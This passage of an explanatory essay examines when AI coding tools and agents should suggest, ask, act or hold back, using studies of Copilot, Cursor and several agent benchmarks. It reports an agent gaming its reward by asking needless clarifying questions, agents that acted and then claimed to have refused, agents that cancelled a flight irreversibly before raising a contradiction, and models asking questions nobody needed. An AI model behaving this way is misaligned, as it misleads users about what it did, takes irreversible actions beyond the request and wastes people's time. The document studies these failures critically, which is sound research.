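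For every 1,000 suggestions that Copilot originally showed, this works out as follows:

| | No filter | Milder filter | Stronger filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suggestions shown | 1,000 | 747 | 471 |
| Accepted | 225 | 212 | 179 |
| Rejected | 775 | 535 | 292 |
| Acceptance rate | 22.5% | 28.3% | 38.0% |

The paper gives a higher acceptance rate for the stronger filter, 45.6%, though Mozannar and colleagues expect that to be an overestimate. Part of the difference comes from an error in their formula. The accepted suggestions that the filter hides make up 4.6% of *all* suggestions, but the formula subtracts only 4.6% of the *accepted* ones. The stronger filter would have hidden about a fifth of the suggestions that programmers accepted. The same error raises the milder filter's reported gain from 5.8 percentage points to 7.2.

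The stronger filter has a higher acceptance rate, but which filter is better depends on how much time suggestions save or waste. Suppose each rejected suggestion wastes 5 seconds and each accepted one saves 15 seconds after subtracting the time spent checking it. Compared with no filter, the milder filter saves about 1,000 seconds per 1,000 suggestions and the stronger one about 1,700. If each accepted suggestion saves a minute instead, the milder filter saves about 390 seconds and the stronger one loses about 350.

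A retrospective test also can't show how programmers would react to the filter. Hiding one suggestion changes what they type next, which changes the later suggestions. Mozannar and colleagues write that it would take a user study to find out whether the filter makes programmers more productive. GitHub added a minimal version to Copilot in 2023. Mozannar and colleagues report that similar filters there increased the acceptance rate, but that doesn't show whether programmers became more productive.

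### When acceptance becomes the reward

A tool could also use the predicted probability of acceptance to choose among several suggestions. Mozannar and colleagues suspected this would favour short ones, because the first line of a long suggestion is more likely to be right than the whole suggestion.

To test this, they took 164 Python problems with known solutions, typically seven lines long. For each problem, they cut the solution off at every possible point and had a model trained on the Copilot data score all the resulting pieces. Every piece was correct as far as it went, so the complete solution was the most useful suggestion. When the model was given only the problem description, the highest-scoring pieces were of all lengths. When at least the first line of the solution was in place, the highest-scoring piece came from the first fifth of the solution in over 60 problems. In at least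 40, it was a single token, the word or fragment of a word that a language model produces in one step.

In an invented example, each of seven lines has an independent 0.9 chance of being right, so the whole block has a 0.48 chance. Each correct line saves 10 seconds, but a block with any mistake in it saves nothing. Before subtracting the time to check them, the block saves 33 seconds on average and the first line alone saves 9. A tool that maximises acceptance would show only the first line, because it is more likely to be right.

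The experiment is only moderate evidence, because no programmer saw the pieces the model chose. The model had also learned from Copilot's own suggestions, which may already have been short. But the reasoning applies to any assistant that learns utilities from clicks. A click is evidence that the user wanted the help, but it doesn't measure how much the help was worth. In the earlier example of calendar views, an assistant rewarded for every accepted offer would always show the week, because it was the safest guess, even though it saved the least work.

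Rejections are just as uninformative about how much a suggestion disrupted the programmer. One rejected suggestion may take a second of their time, while another makes them forget what they were about to write. Some may even have helped, as Mozannar and colleagues point out. A hidden suggestion produces no click, so a completion tool, like Lookout, may need to make a few extra offers to learn.

It is safer to use clicks to estimate what the user wants, as Lookout did, and to get the utilities from another source. For code, a company could measure how long tasks take or how much of the accepted code remains a week later.

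### Rewards at Cursor

Cursor, a code editor with its own completion model, trains that model directly on which suggestions users accept and reject. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrates the method with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. The expected reward for showing a suggestion is then positive only if the probability of acceptance is above 0.25. In this example, Jain starts with that threshold and chooses the rewards to produce it. The rewards imply that a rejected suggestion does a third as much harm as an accepted one does good, but Jain doesn't measure either.

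Cursor's actual reward also accounts for a suggestion's size, which should reduce the preference for short ones. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, with an acceptance rate 28% higher. If both figures are relative to the old model, users accepted about as many suggestions as before and had fewer to reject. That is a good sign, but Jain doesn't report whether they finished their work sooner.

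Cursor later had trouble with a similar method for Composer, its coding agent, which edits code on request. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that Composer began to ask clarifying questions to put off risky edits. The reward penalised bad edits but not edits that Composer never made, so asking avoided the penalty. Edits would have become much rarer if this had continued, so Cursor changed the reward. In Lookout's terms, the training had left out the downside of a needless question. Cursor also tracks how many of the agent's edits stay in the code, which is a better sign of their value than the first click.

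### Help that programmers didn't ask for

Grey text at the cursor is easy to ignore. Researchers have since tested assistants that send programmers messages or change their code without being asked.

In *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025), Pu, Lazaro and colleagues had 18 computer science students complete three small Python projects, using a different version of a GPT-4-based assistant for each. One version only responded to requests. Another also stepped in unprompted, for example after the student ran the program. The third did the same but showed its activity with a visible cursor and attached its conversations to particular lines of code.

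The students took about 35 seconds to interpret each response from the version that waited for requests, and 19 or 20 seconds with the other two. However, they didn't finish the projects significantly faster with those two, and they felt more disrupted. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated disruption at 1.6 for the version that waited, 4.6 for the one that stepped in, and 3.8 for the one with the visible cursor. Pu and colleagues conclude that the visible cursor and local conversations eased the disruption, but the difference between 4.6 and 3.8 wasn't statistically significant.

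Interruptions may have used up the time saved on interpretation. If so, a suggestion takes up more time than it takes to check. But the study, with 18 students, may also have been too small to detect a modest gain in speed.

*Need Help?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), presented at the same 2025 conference, found a clearer benefit. Each of 65 students worked for 20 minutes with an ordinary chat assistant and 20 minutes with one of three versions that also made suggestions unprompted. All the assistants used GPT-4o. The basic version waited at least 20 seconds between suggestions. The second could also preview its changes in the student's code. The third, a persistent version, waited only 5 seconds and made more suggestions at once.

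| Version | Increase in tests passed | Students who preferred it to ordinary chat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic | 18% | 90% |
| With preview | 12% | 80% |
| Persistent | 12% | 47% |

All three increases were statistically significant, but the unprompted help may not be the only cause. Unlike the others, the ordinary chat assistant had no access to the student's code. Some of the benefit could therefore have come from better-informed answers, which an assistant could also give on request.

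The persistent version also illustrates the problem with rewarding clicks. Students opened 9.5 of its suggestions per task, compared with 6.4 for the basic version, but copied code from fewer of them (2.1 compared with 3.1). Although these differences weren't statistically significant, an assistant rewarded for opened suggestions would have moved towards the version that students liked least.

Both experiments gave students short, assigned tasks. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) instead followed 15 professional developers for five days of normal work in a JetBrains code editor. The assistant offered to improve their code at certain moments. Developers took up 52% of the offers that came after a commit, which saves a finished set of changes to the project's history. They took up only 31% of the follow-up offers that came just after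 they had declined an edit by the AI, and dismissed 62%.

Developers also responded to unprompted suggestions in 45 seconds on average, compared with 101 seconds for those they had requested. People may request help with harder problems, so this difference doesn't show that unprompted help is more efficient. These times cover only suggestions that developers accepted or copied. The study had no control group, and the number of active machines fell from 18 to 8 over the five days, so the later results come from developers who kept using the tool.

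The students in Pu and colleagues' study likewise welcomed help at natural breaks. They engaged with two-thirds of the offers made after they ran their program. They were less happy with offers triggered by 30 seconds of inactivity, because they had often stopped to think and wanted to try solving the problem themselves first. Copilot also shows suggestions when typing stops, but a pause alone is weak evidence that a programmer wants one.

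## Language-model agents: when a question is worth its cost

A language-model agent carries out a task itself, whereas a code-completion tool only makes suggestions, which the programmer can ignore. The model picks each step, and the surrounding software executes it with tools such as a web browser, an email account or a payment service. If a user types "sort out lunch with Bob on Thursday", the agent might search for restaurants, reserve a table, write to Bob and move another meeting.

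Lookout's rule still applies in principle, but it requires much more information. Lookout had only to estimate whether the user wanted the calendar, so one probability and six utilities were enough. The lunch request leaves open the restaurant, the hour, the budget and who pays. With ten plausible versions of the request and five possible actions, the agent needs 50 utilities and a probability for each version. It also has to choose what to ask, since knowing the hour won't settle the budget.

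Lookout also made only one decision per message, while an agent may make dozens for a single request. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that an agent can be well calibrated at every step and still badly calibrated about the whole task. Suppose an agent takes ten steps, each with a 95% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, about 60% of its runs are free of errors. If every error instead comes from an early misunderstanding that spoils all ten steps, 95% of runs are free of errors, because the errors all fall in the same 5%. In tests with four models and up to 50 steps, Lin and colleagues found that errors at different steps were linked. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number.

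Lookout's classifier was trained on labelled messages, but developers of language-model agents don't have hundreds of labelled examples of a particular user's lunch preferences, so they usually prompt the language model for a probability. An agent's mistakes can also be harder to undo, because it may already have cancelled a flight or sent a payment, whereas Lookout's user could close an unwanted form.

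### The value of information

The *value of information* is the amount by which an answer should improve a decision, on average. To find it, take the expected utility of the best action after each possible answer, weight it by the probability of that answer, and subtract the expected utility of the best action now:

VoI(q) = Σ p(y) V(after y) − V(now)

The sum runs over the possible answers y to the question q, and V is the expected utility of the best available action. The agent should ask q when VoI(q) is greater than the cost of asking.

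This is Lookout's rule in another form. In the worked example with six utilities, acting and staying silent both have an expected utility of 0.64 when the goal probability is 0.6. If the assistant knew what the user wanted, it would always get the best outcome, with a utility of 1.0, so a perfect answer would add 0.36. Asking lowers utility by 0.3 for a user who wants the calendar and by 0.2 for one who doesn't, an expected loss of 0.26. The difference is 0.10, the same margin by which asking beat the other two options.

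| Goal probability | Value of a perfect answer | Cost of asking | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.22 | −0.10 |
| 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| 0.7 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.29 | −0.20 |

The difference is zero at Lookout's two thresholds, 0.4 and 0.7. The new form is more convenient for an agent with many possible goals because it works for any number of goals and actions and lets the agent compare several questions.

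An answer has no value if the agent would do the same thing whatever the user said. If the one good restaurant near Bob's office serves lunch only at noon, the agent doesn't need to ask what time the user prefers, however unsure it is of the answer.

Answers can also be wrong. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) considers an agent that must decide whether a new statement about its user's preferences is genuine or comes from an attacker. If a wrong decision loses one unit, asking is better whenever the cost of the question plus the error rate of the answer is below the error rate without asking. An agent that would be wrong 25% of the time without asking should ask if the question costs 0.10 and the answer is wrong 5% of the time, since the total of 0.15 is less than 0.25. If it would be wrong only 12% of the time, it has no such reason to ask.

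The same reasoning covers requests for approval. Suppose, again with invented figures, that users refuse 2% of the actions an agent proposes and each request takes five seconds to answer. If an unwanted action takes 20 seconds to undo, asking saves an average of 0.4 seconds, so it isn't worth the five seconds. If the action would destroy four hours of work, asking saves an average of almost five minutes. The agent should ask when the harm exceeds 250 seconds. If users approve so many requests that they stop reading and catch only half of the unwanted actions, the threshold rises to 500 seconds.

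### A test of the rule on language models

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turned the definition into a procedure that any language model can follow without further training:

1. The model assigns a probability to each candidate, such as each disease that might explain a patient's symptoms.
2. It proposes a few questions with a fixed set of answers, usually yes or no.
3. It predicts how the user would answer each question if each candidate in turn were the right one. Combined with the candidates' probabilities, these predictions give the probability of each answer.
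4. For every possible answer, the model re-estimates the candidates' probabilities as if the user had given it. The program then finds the best action and its expected utility.
5. The program calculates each question's value and subtracts its cost. If the best question has a result above zero, the agent asks it. Otherwise it acts.

After a real answer, the procedure starts again, up to a maximum number of questions.

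Dong and colleagues tested this approach on four tasks with two models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the first, a guessing game, the agent had to identify one of 100 animals, and a correct guess was worth 1. In a medical version of the game, based on real doctor-patient conversations, it had to pick one of 15 diseases, and a correct diagnosis was worth 10. In the third task, the agent saw which flights a user had chosen in five earlier rounds and predicted the user's choice among three new ones. In the fourth, an online shopping task, the researchers had removed details from the customer's request.

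They compared the procedure with four simpler policies: never asking, always asking a fixed number of questions, telling the model to ask when necessary, and asking until the model's stated confidence reached a threshold. The table shows the results for GPT-4.1 when the agent knew the true cost of a question. The scores for the two guessing tasks work out as a total for ten animal games and one diagnosis, so the maximum is 20.

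| Task | Cost per question | Value of information | Best simpler policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Animals and diagnosis | 0.01 | 14.14 | 14.40 (20 questions per animal, 10 per diagnosis) |
| Animals and diagnosis | 0.05 | 9.07 | 8.30 (10 questions) |
| Flights | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.32 (3 or 4 questions) |
| Flights | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.22 (2 questions) |
| Shopping | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.60 (confidence of 0.9) |
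| Shopping | 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.54 (no questions) |

The procedure did well without tuning. The best simpler policy changed from row to row, but Dong and colleagues could identify it only after seeing the results. Their claim that the procedure matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions is still generous, since it evidently counts narrow losses as matches.

Gemini was tested on the two guessing tasks at five costs per question. The procedure won by 0.34 points at a cost of 0.01, by 0.84 at 0.02 and by 1.36 at 0.05. It lost by 0.90 at 0.10 and by 0.96 at 0.20, where never asking would have been best. The size of these margins is uncertain because another table in the same paper gives noticeably lower scores for the same model and tasks.

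Unless the losses at high costs were bad luck, the model overestimated what the answers would be worth. An agent asks only when it expects to gain, so if its probabilities are right, it does at least as well on average as one that never asks.

The animal game suggests the same. At the start, the agent's best guess has a 1% chance of being right. One yes-or-no answer can raise that to 2% at most, so the first question is worth at most 0.01. Each question cost 0.05, so by this calculation the agent should have guessed at once. GPT-4.1 asked more than 11 questions per game, probably because it became far too confident after each imagined answer. It did well anyway. The procedure values only one question at a time, but a series of questions can be worth much more than the first one alone, and the model's overconfidence seems to have partly offset this error. In their 1991 paper on diagnosis,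 Heckerman and colleagues had looked for a practical way to value several pieces of evidence together.

Dong and colleagues also show why the stakes matter. In one diagnosis, the model's stated confidence in the wrong disease reached 90% after nine questions. A confidence threshold of 0.9 would have stopped there, but another question was still worth 0.70 because a correct diagnosis was worth 10, so the agent continued and changed its answer. In an animal game with the same cost per question, it stopped after eight questions with the right animal, although its stated confidence was 55%. The threshold would have required nine more questions.

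Dong and colleagues describe the method as parameter-free because it has no threshold to tune. But someone still has to supply the utilities and the cost of a question, which was already the hardest part of Lookout's rule. They chose both themselves and made every question cost the same, although a tenth question probably annoys people more than a first.

### Uncertainty that a question can remove

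An agent may be unsure because the request is vague or because the task is difficult. If a user asks for "a shirt" without giving a size, asking for the size helps. If the user has described the shirt exactly but the shop has hundreds of similar ones, the user can't add much. A single confidence score doesn't distinguish the two cases.

In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) therefore had agents output two numbers at each step. *Request uncertainty* runs from 0, for a request with exactly one correct reading, to 1, for one that lacks critical details. *Action confidence* is the agent's estimate that its next action will help, given its current understanding of the task. The prompt required the agent to ask for clarification if request uncertainty was 0.5 or more.

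Matsnev tested this on an online shop and on simulated household tasks such as putting a mug on a desk. For half of the tasks, Matsnev removed a detail from the request, such as the colour of a product or where to put the mug. If the agent asked about the missing detail, it received the full request and carried on. Five language models each attempted 100 tasks per setting. Matsnev compared this approach with an agent that stated a single confidence score and with one that also kept its earlier scores in view.

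The main measure was F1, which combines the share of the agent's questions that were warranted with the share of incomplete requests it asked about. On the household tasks, the two-number method raised average F1 by 73% over a single score and by 36% over a single score with memory.

The table averages the results over the five models and adds a policy that Matsnev didn't report, asking about every request:

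| Method | Household: F1 | Household: right decisions | Shop: F1 | Shop: right decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single score | 0.39 | 58% | 0.18 | 32% |
| Single score with memory | 0.50 | 63% | 0.21 | 29% |
| Two numbers | 0.68 | 68% | 0.46 | 49% |
| Always asking | 0.67 | 50% | 0.67 | 50% |

On the household tasks, the two numbers helped agents tell complete requests from incomplete ones. In the shop, agents using them made the right decision only about half the time on average, although this was much better than the alternatives. Results varied widely between models, with GLM-4.7 deciding correctly for 72% of the shop requests and GPT-OSS-120B for only 21%.

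The extra instructions may also have made agents slightly worse at the tasks themselves. Across the study's five benchmarks, average success was 28.6% with a single score, 27.8% with memory and 27.0% with two numbers. These differences are small enough to be partly chance, but with GPT-5.1, success on a set of simulated websites fell from 32.1% to 19.2%. Matsnev found that agents sometimes spent most of their reasoning on whether the request was complete and little on what to do next.

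Stated confidence was too high throughout. For GPT-5.1, the average gap between confidence and actual success ranged from 24 to 66 percentage points, depending on the method and benchmark. An agent that feeds such numbers into Lookout's rule will act too often. Request uncertainty also doesn't depend on the stakes, so a missing colour gets the same score whether the agent is adding a shirt to a basket or paying for a car.

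### When agents should hold back

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, tested whether agents notice when they shouldn't carry out a task. They wrote software that generated 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces, where the agent has tools to read records, check conditions and make changes. The agent should complete the first task in each pair. The second differs in one detail that makes it wrong to continue, such as a missing value, conflicting records or a failed tool, so the agent should refuse or ask for clarification.

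An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that decides at random can't exceed 25%. If the task involves making changes, a program checks whether the agent made them. A language model also judges whether the agent's final message was a refusal or a question. Three people reviewed 100 of the pairs, and each considered at least 94% of them well designed.

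The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled 59.5% of the pairs correctly, and Claude Opus 4.7 handled 59.4%. The average was 45.7%. Models completed 80.6% of the tasks they should have completed, but held back on only 59.1% of those where they should have held back. Opus 4.7 was the only model that was better at holding back than at acting.

Agents did best when they lacked a tool, which they presumably noticed as soon as they looked for it. On average, they got 67% of these pairs right, compared with 28% of pairs in which two records contradicted each other. When a problem came to light during the task, 74% of the agents that failed to hold back had already received the relevant information from a tool.

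The most worrying result is that agents were barely more cautious about irreversible actions than about requests for information. Liu and colleagues found that agents refused or asked in 63% of the cases that involved changes and 62% of those that only required information. By Lookout's rule, agents should hold back more readily before changing something than before writing a report.

In one task, the user asked an agent to cancel a flight and rebook, but the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Seven models cancelled the flight before they pointed out the contradiction. The user's answer can't undo the cancellation, so a question has its full value only if the agent asks it before the irreversible step.

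Sometimes the agent can get the answer without asking the user. Suppose a seat on the later flight is worth 1, the original seat 0.6 and no seat 0, and the later flight has space with a probability of 0.8. Cancelling the original seat at once has an expected utility of 0.8. If the agent first checks for space and keeps the original seat when there is none, the expected utility is 0.92, so a single search adds 0.12.

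In 2.6% of the cases where agents should have held back, they went ahead or delivered the result and then claimed to have refused. That is worse than a mistake they don't hide, because the user has no reason to look for the damage. In another 17.8%, they did nothing harmful but didn't explain the problem, so the user might wait for a result that will never come. In one simulation, three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the account balance was too low.

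These results come from a sandbox, and the agents ran each task once. Companies can add safeguards outside the model, such as a payment limit or a required confirmation. The newest models in the test were GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, so later models may do better.

### Questions that nobody needed

In *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) found the opposite error in a later set of models. The tasks involve assigning objects, scheduling meetings, choosing a flat for a group, and matching people to each other. Each task leaves a preference or the group's objective open, or sets constraints that may be impossible to meet.

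The right response depends on whether the missing preference affects the choice. If the same flat is best however one person ranks two of the options, the model should choose it without asking. If the best flat depends on the ranking, the model should ask. If no flat satisfies both the budget and the limit on commuting time, no answer about preferences will help, and the model should propose the smallest permitted change to the constraints. The tasks come in pairs, as in the work of Liu and colleagues, so half of the 4,320 required the model to act.

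GPT-6 Astra made the right choice in 92.6% of the tasks and got both halves right in 85.6% of the pairs. Of its 321 errors, 303 came in tasks where it should simply have acted. It got 14% of those tasks wrong, compared with fewer than 1% of the tasks that needed a question or a change. Claude Sonnet 5 made 551 errors, including 468 in tasks where it should simply have acted.

The unnecessary questions had zero value of information. The models correctly detected that something was missing, but failed to infer that it made no difference to the decision.

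They did better when the prompt specified more precisely what an answer had to contain, and better still when it also asked for supporting evidence, such as the best action under each possible preference. The table shows the share of pairs in which both decisions were right, on a subset of the tasks:

| Prompt | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 85.7% | 74.1% | 84.4% |
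| Exact answer format | 89.2% | 81.7% | 91.6% |
| Exact format and evidence | 95.2% | 88.7% | 94.0% |

A plausible reason is that the request for evidence makes the model do most of the calculation. Once it has written down the best flat for each ranking and the same flat comes up twice, it has little reason to ask. However, the format alone improved the results, so some of the original errors depended on wording and the 14% isn't a fixed property of the model.

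Li and colleagues' criterion leaves out probabilities and the cost of asking. Under it, an agent should ask whenever the best flat depends on the answer, even if one answer is 99% likely and the two flats are almost equally good. An agent using Lookout's rule would often just choose the flat that suits the likelier answer, so it could lose marks in this test for asking too little even if it followed the rule perfectly.

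### Why some tests find too few questions and others too many

Both tests included Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the difference in results can't be due only to newer models asking more than older ones, though that may contribute. In the simulated workplaces, Gemini completed 90.5% of the tasks it should have completed and held back in only 65.4% of the others. In Li and colleagues' tasks, it often asked about the group's objective when it could have acted.

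A more likely explanation is where the uncertainty appears. Li and colleagues state it in the prompt and list asking among the permitted responses, so the model can hardly overlook it, and the hard part is showing that it is harmless. In most of Liu and colleagues' tasks, the problem is one detail among many instructions and tool results. The agent is already working to finish the task, and it has to recognise that the detail matters and then stop.

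Both results would follow if models respond to how obvious an information gap is instead of calculating what an answer would change. Dong and colleagues' experiment supports this. When they told GPT-4.1 to ask whenever it needed to, it asked too much in an animal game that is all about questions and too little in a flight task that looks like an ordinary choice. It asked almost 18 questions per animal game and got 68% right, while the value-of-information procedure asked about 12 and got 76% right. With flights, it asked an average of only 0.56 questions and earned a reward of 0.20, while the procedure asked 1.5 and earned 0.36.

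A general instruction to ask more, or to ask less, would therefore fix one error and worsen the other. Li and colleagues found that reminding models they could ask or propose a change made little difference once the answer format was clear.

None of these experiments shows how often agents in everyday use ask questions or how often people approve what they propose, and the right balance also depends on these rates. Half of the requests in the tests by Matsnev, by Liu and colleagues, and by Li and colleagues needed some kind of intervention. If only 5% of real requests do, an agent that asks needlessly in 14% of the others will ask almost three unnecessary questions for each necessary one.

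### Staying silent now and speaking later

An agent that can act at any time can also wait and decide again later. In the example with a goal probability of 0.6, asking at once has an expected utility of 0.74. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the user will write to Bob within the hour and make clear whether they want the lunch in the calendar. If that happens, the assistant can do the right thing without asking, for a utility of 1.0. If not, and the goal probability is still 0.6, it can ask then, for 0.74. Waiting first has an expected utility of 0.87, so it is better than asking now if the delay reduces utility by less than 0.13.

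Yang (2026), in *Proactive AI*, proposes a way for conversational systems to track such postponed decisions. Yang cites Horvitz on when a system should intervene and adds a queue of things the system might do later. An entry can be a message ready to send or a time to reconsider the situation. New events can cancel, change or postpone any entry, and the system must check each entry again before acting on it.

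In Yang's example, a user mentions an interview the next day, and the system prepares a good-luck message to send in the morning. The user then writes that the employer has cancelled the interview. An ordinary timer would send the message anyway. With Yang's queue, the system revises its plans after the cancellation, and the final check gives it another chance to withdraw the message. For anything further ahead, Yang recommends scheduling only a time to reconsider, because a message written in advance may no longer fit.

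The Electric Elves also planned several steps ahead, but Friday computed its policy for one meeting at a time, with a known starting time. Yang's queue must handle conversations that have no fixed end. To keep them from stalling, the system periodically decides whether to write. Yang also includes an optional limit on silence. Once it passes, the system must send something at the next opportunity, unless the user's settings forbid contact.

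Yang presents this as a framework with formal rules and doesn't list a trial with users among its contributions. Rechecking every planned message is easy to justify, since the check can prevent an embarrassing mistake and doesn't interrupt anyone. The limit on silence is harder to reconcile with expected utility, because it forces the system to speak even when silence is best. That may suit a companion app whose users want to hear from it, but an assistant like Lookout would interrupt people whose mail contained nothing to schedule.
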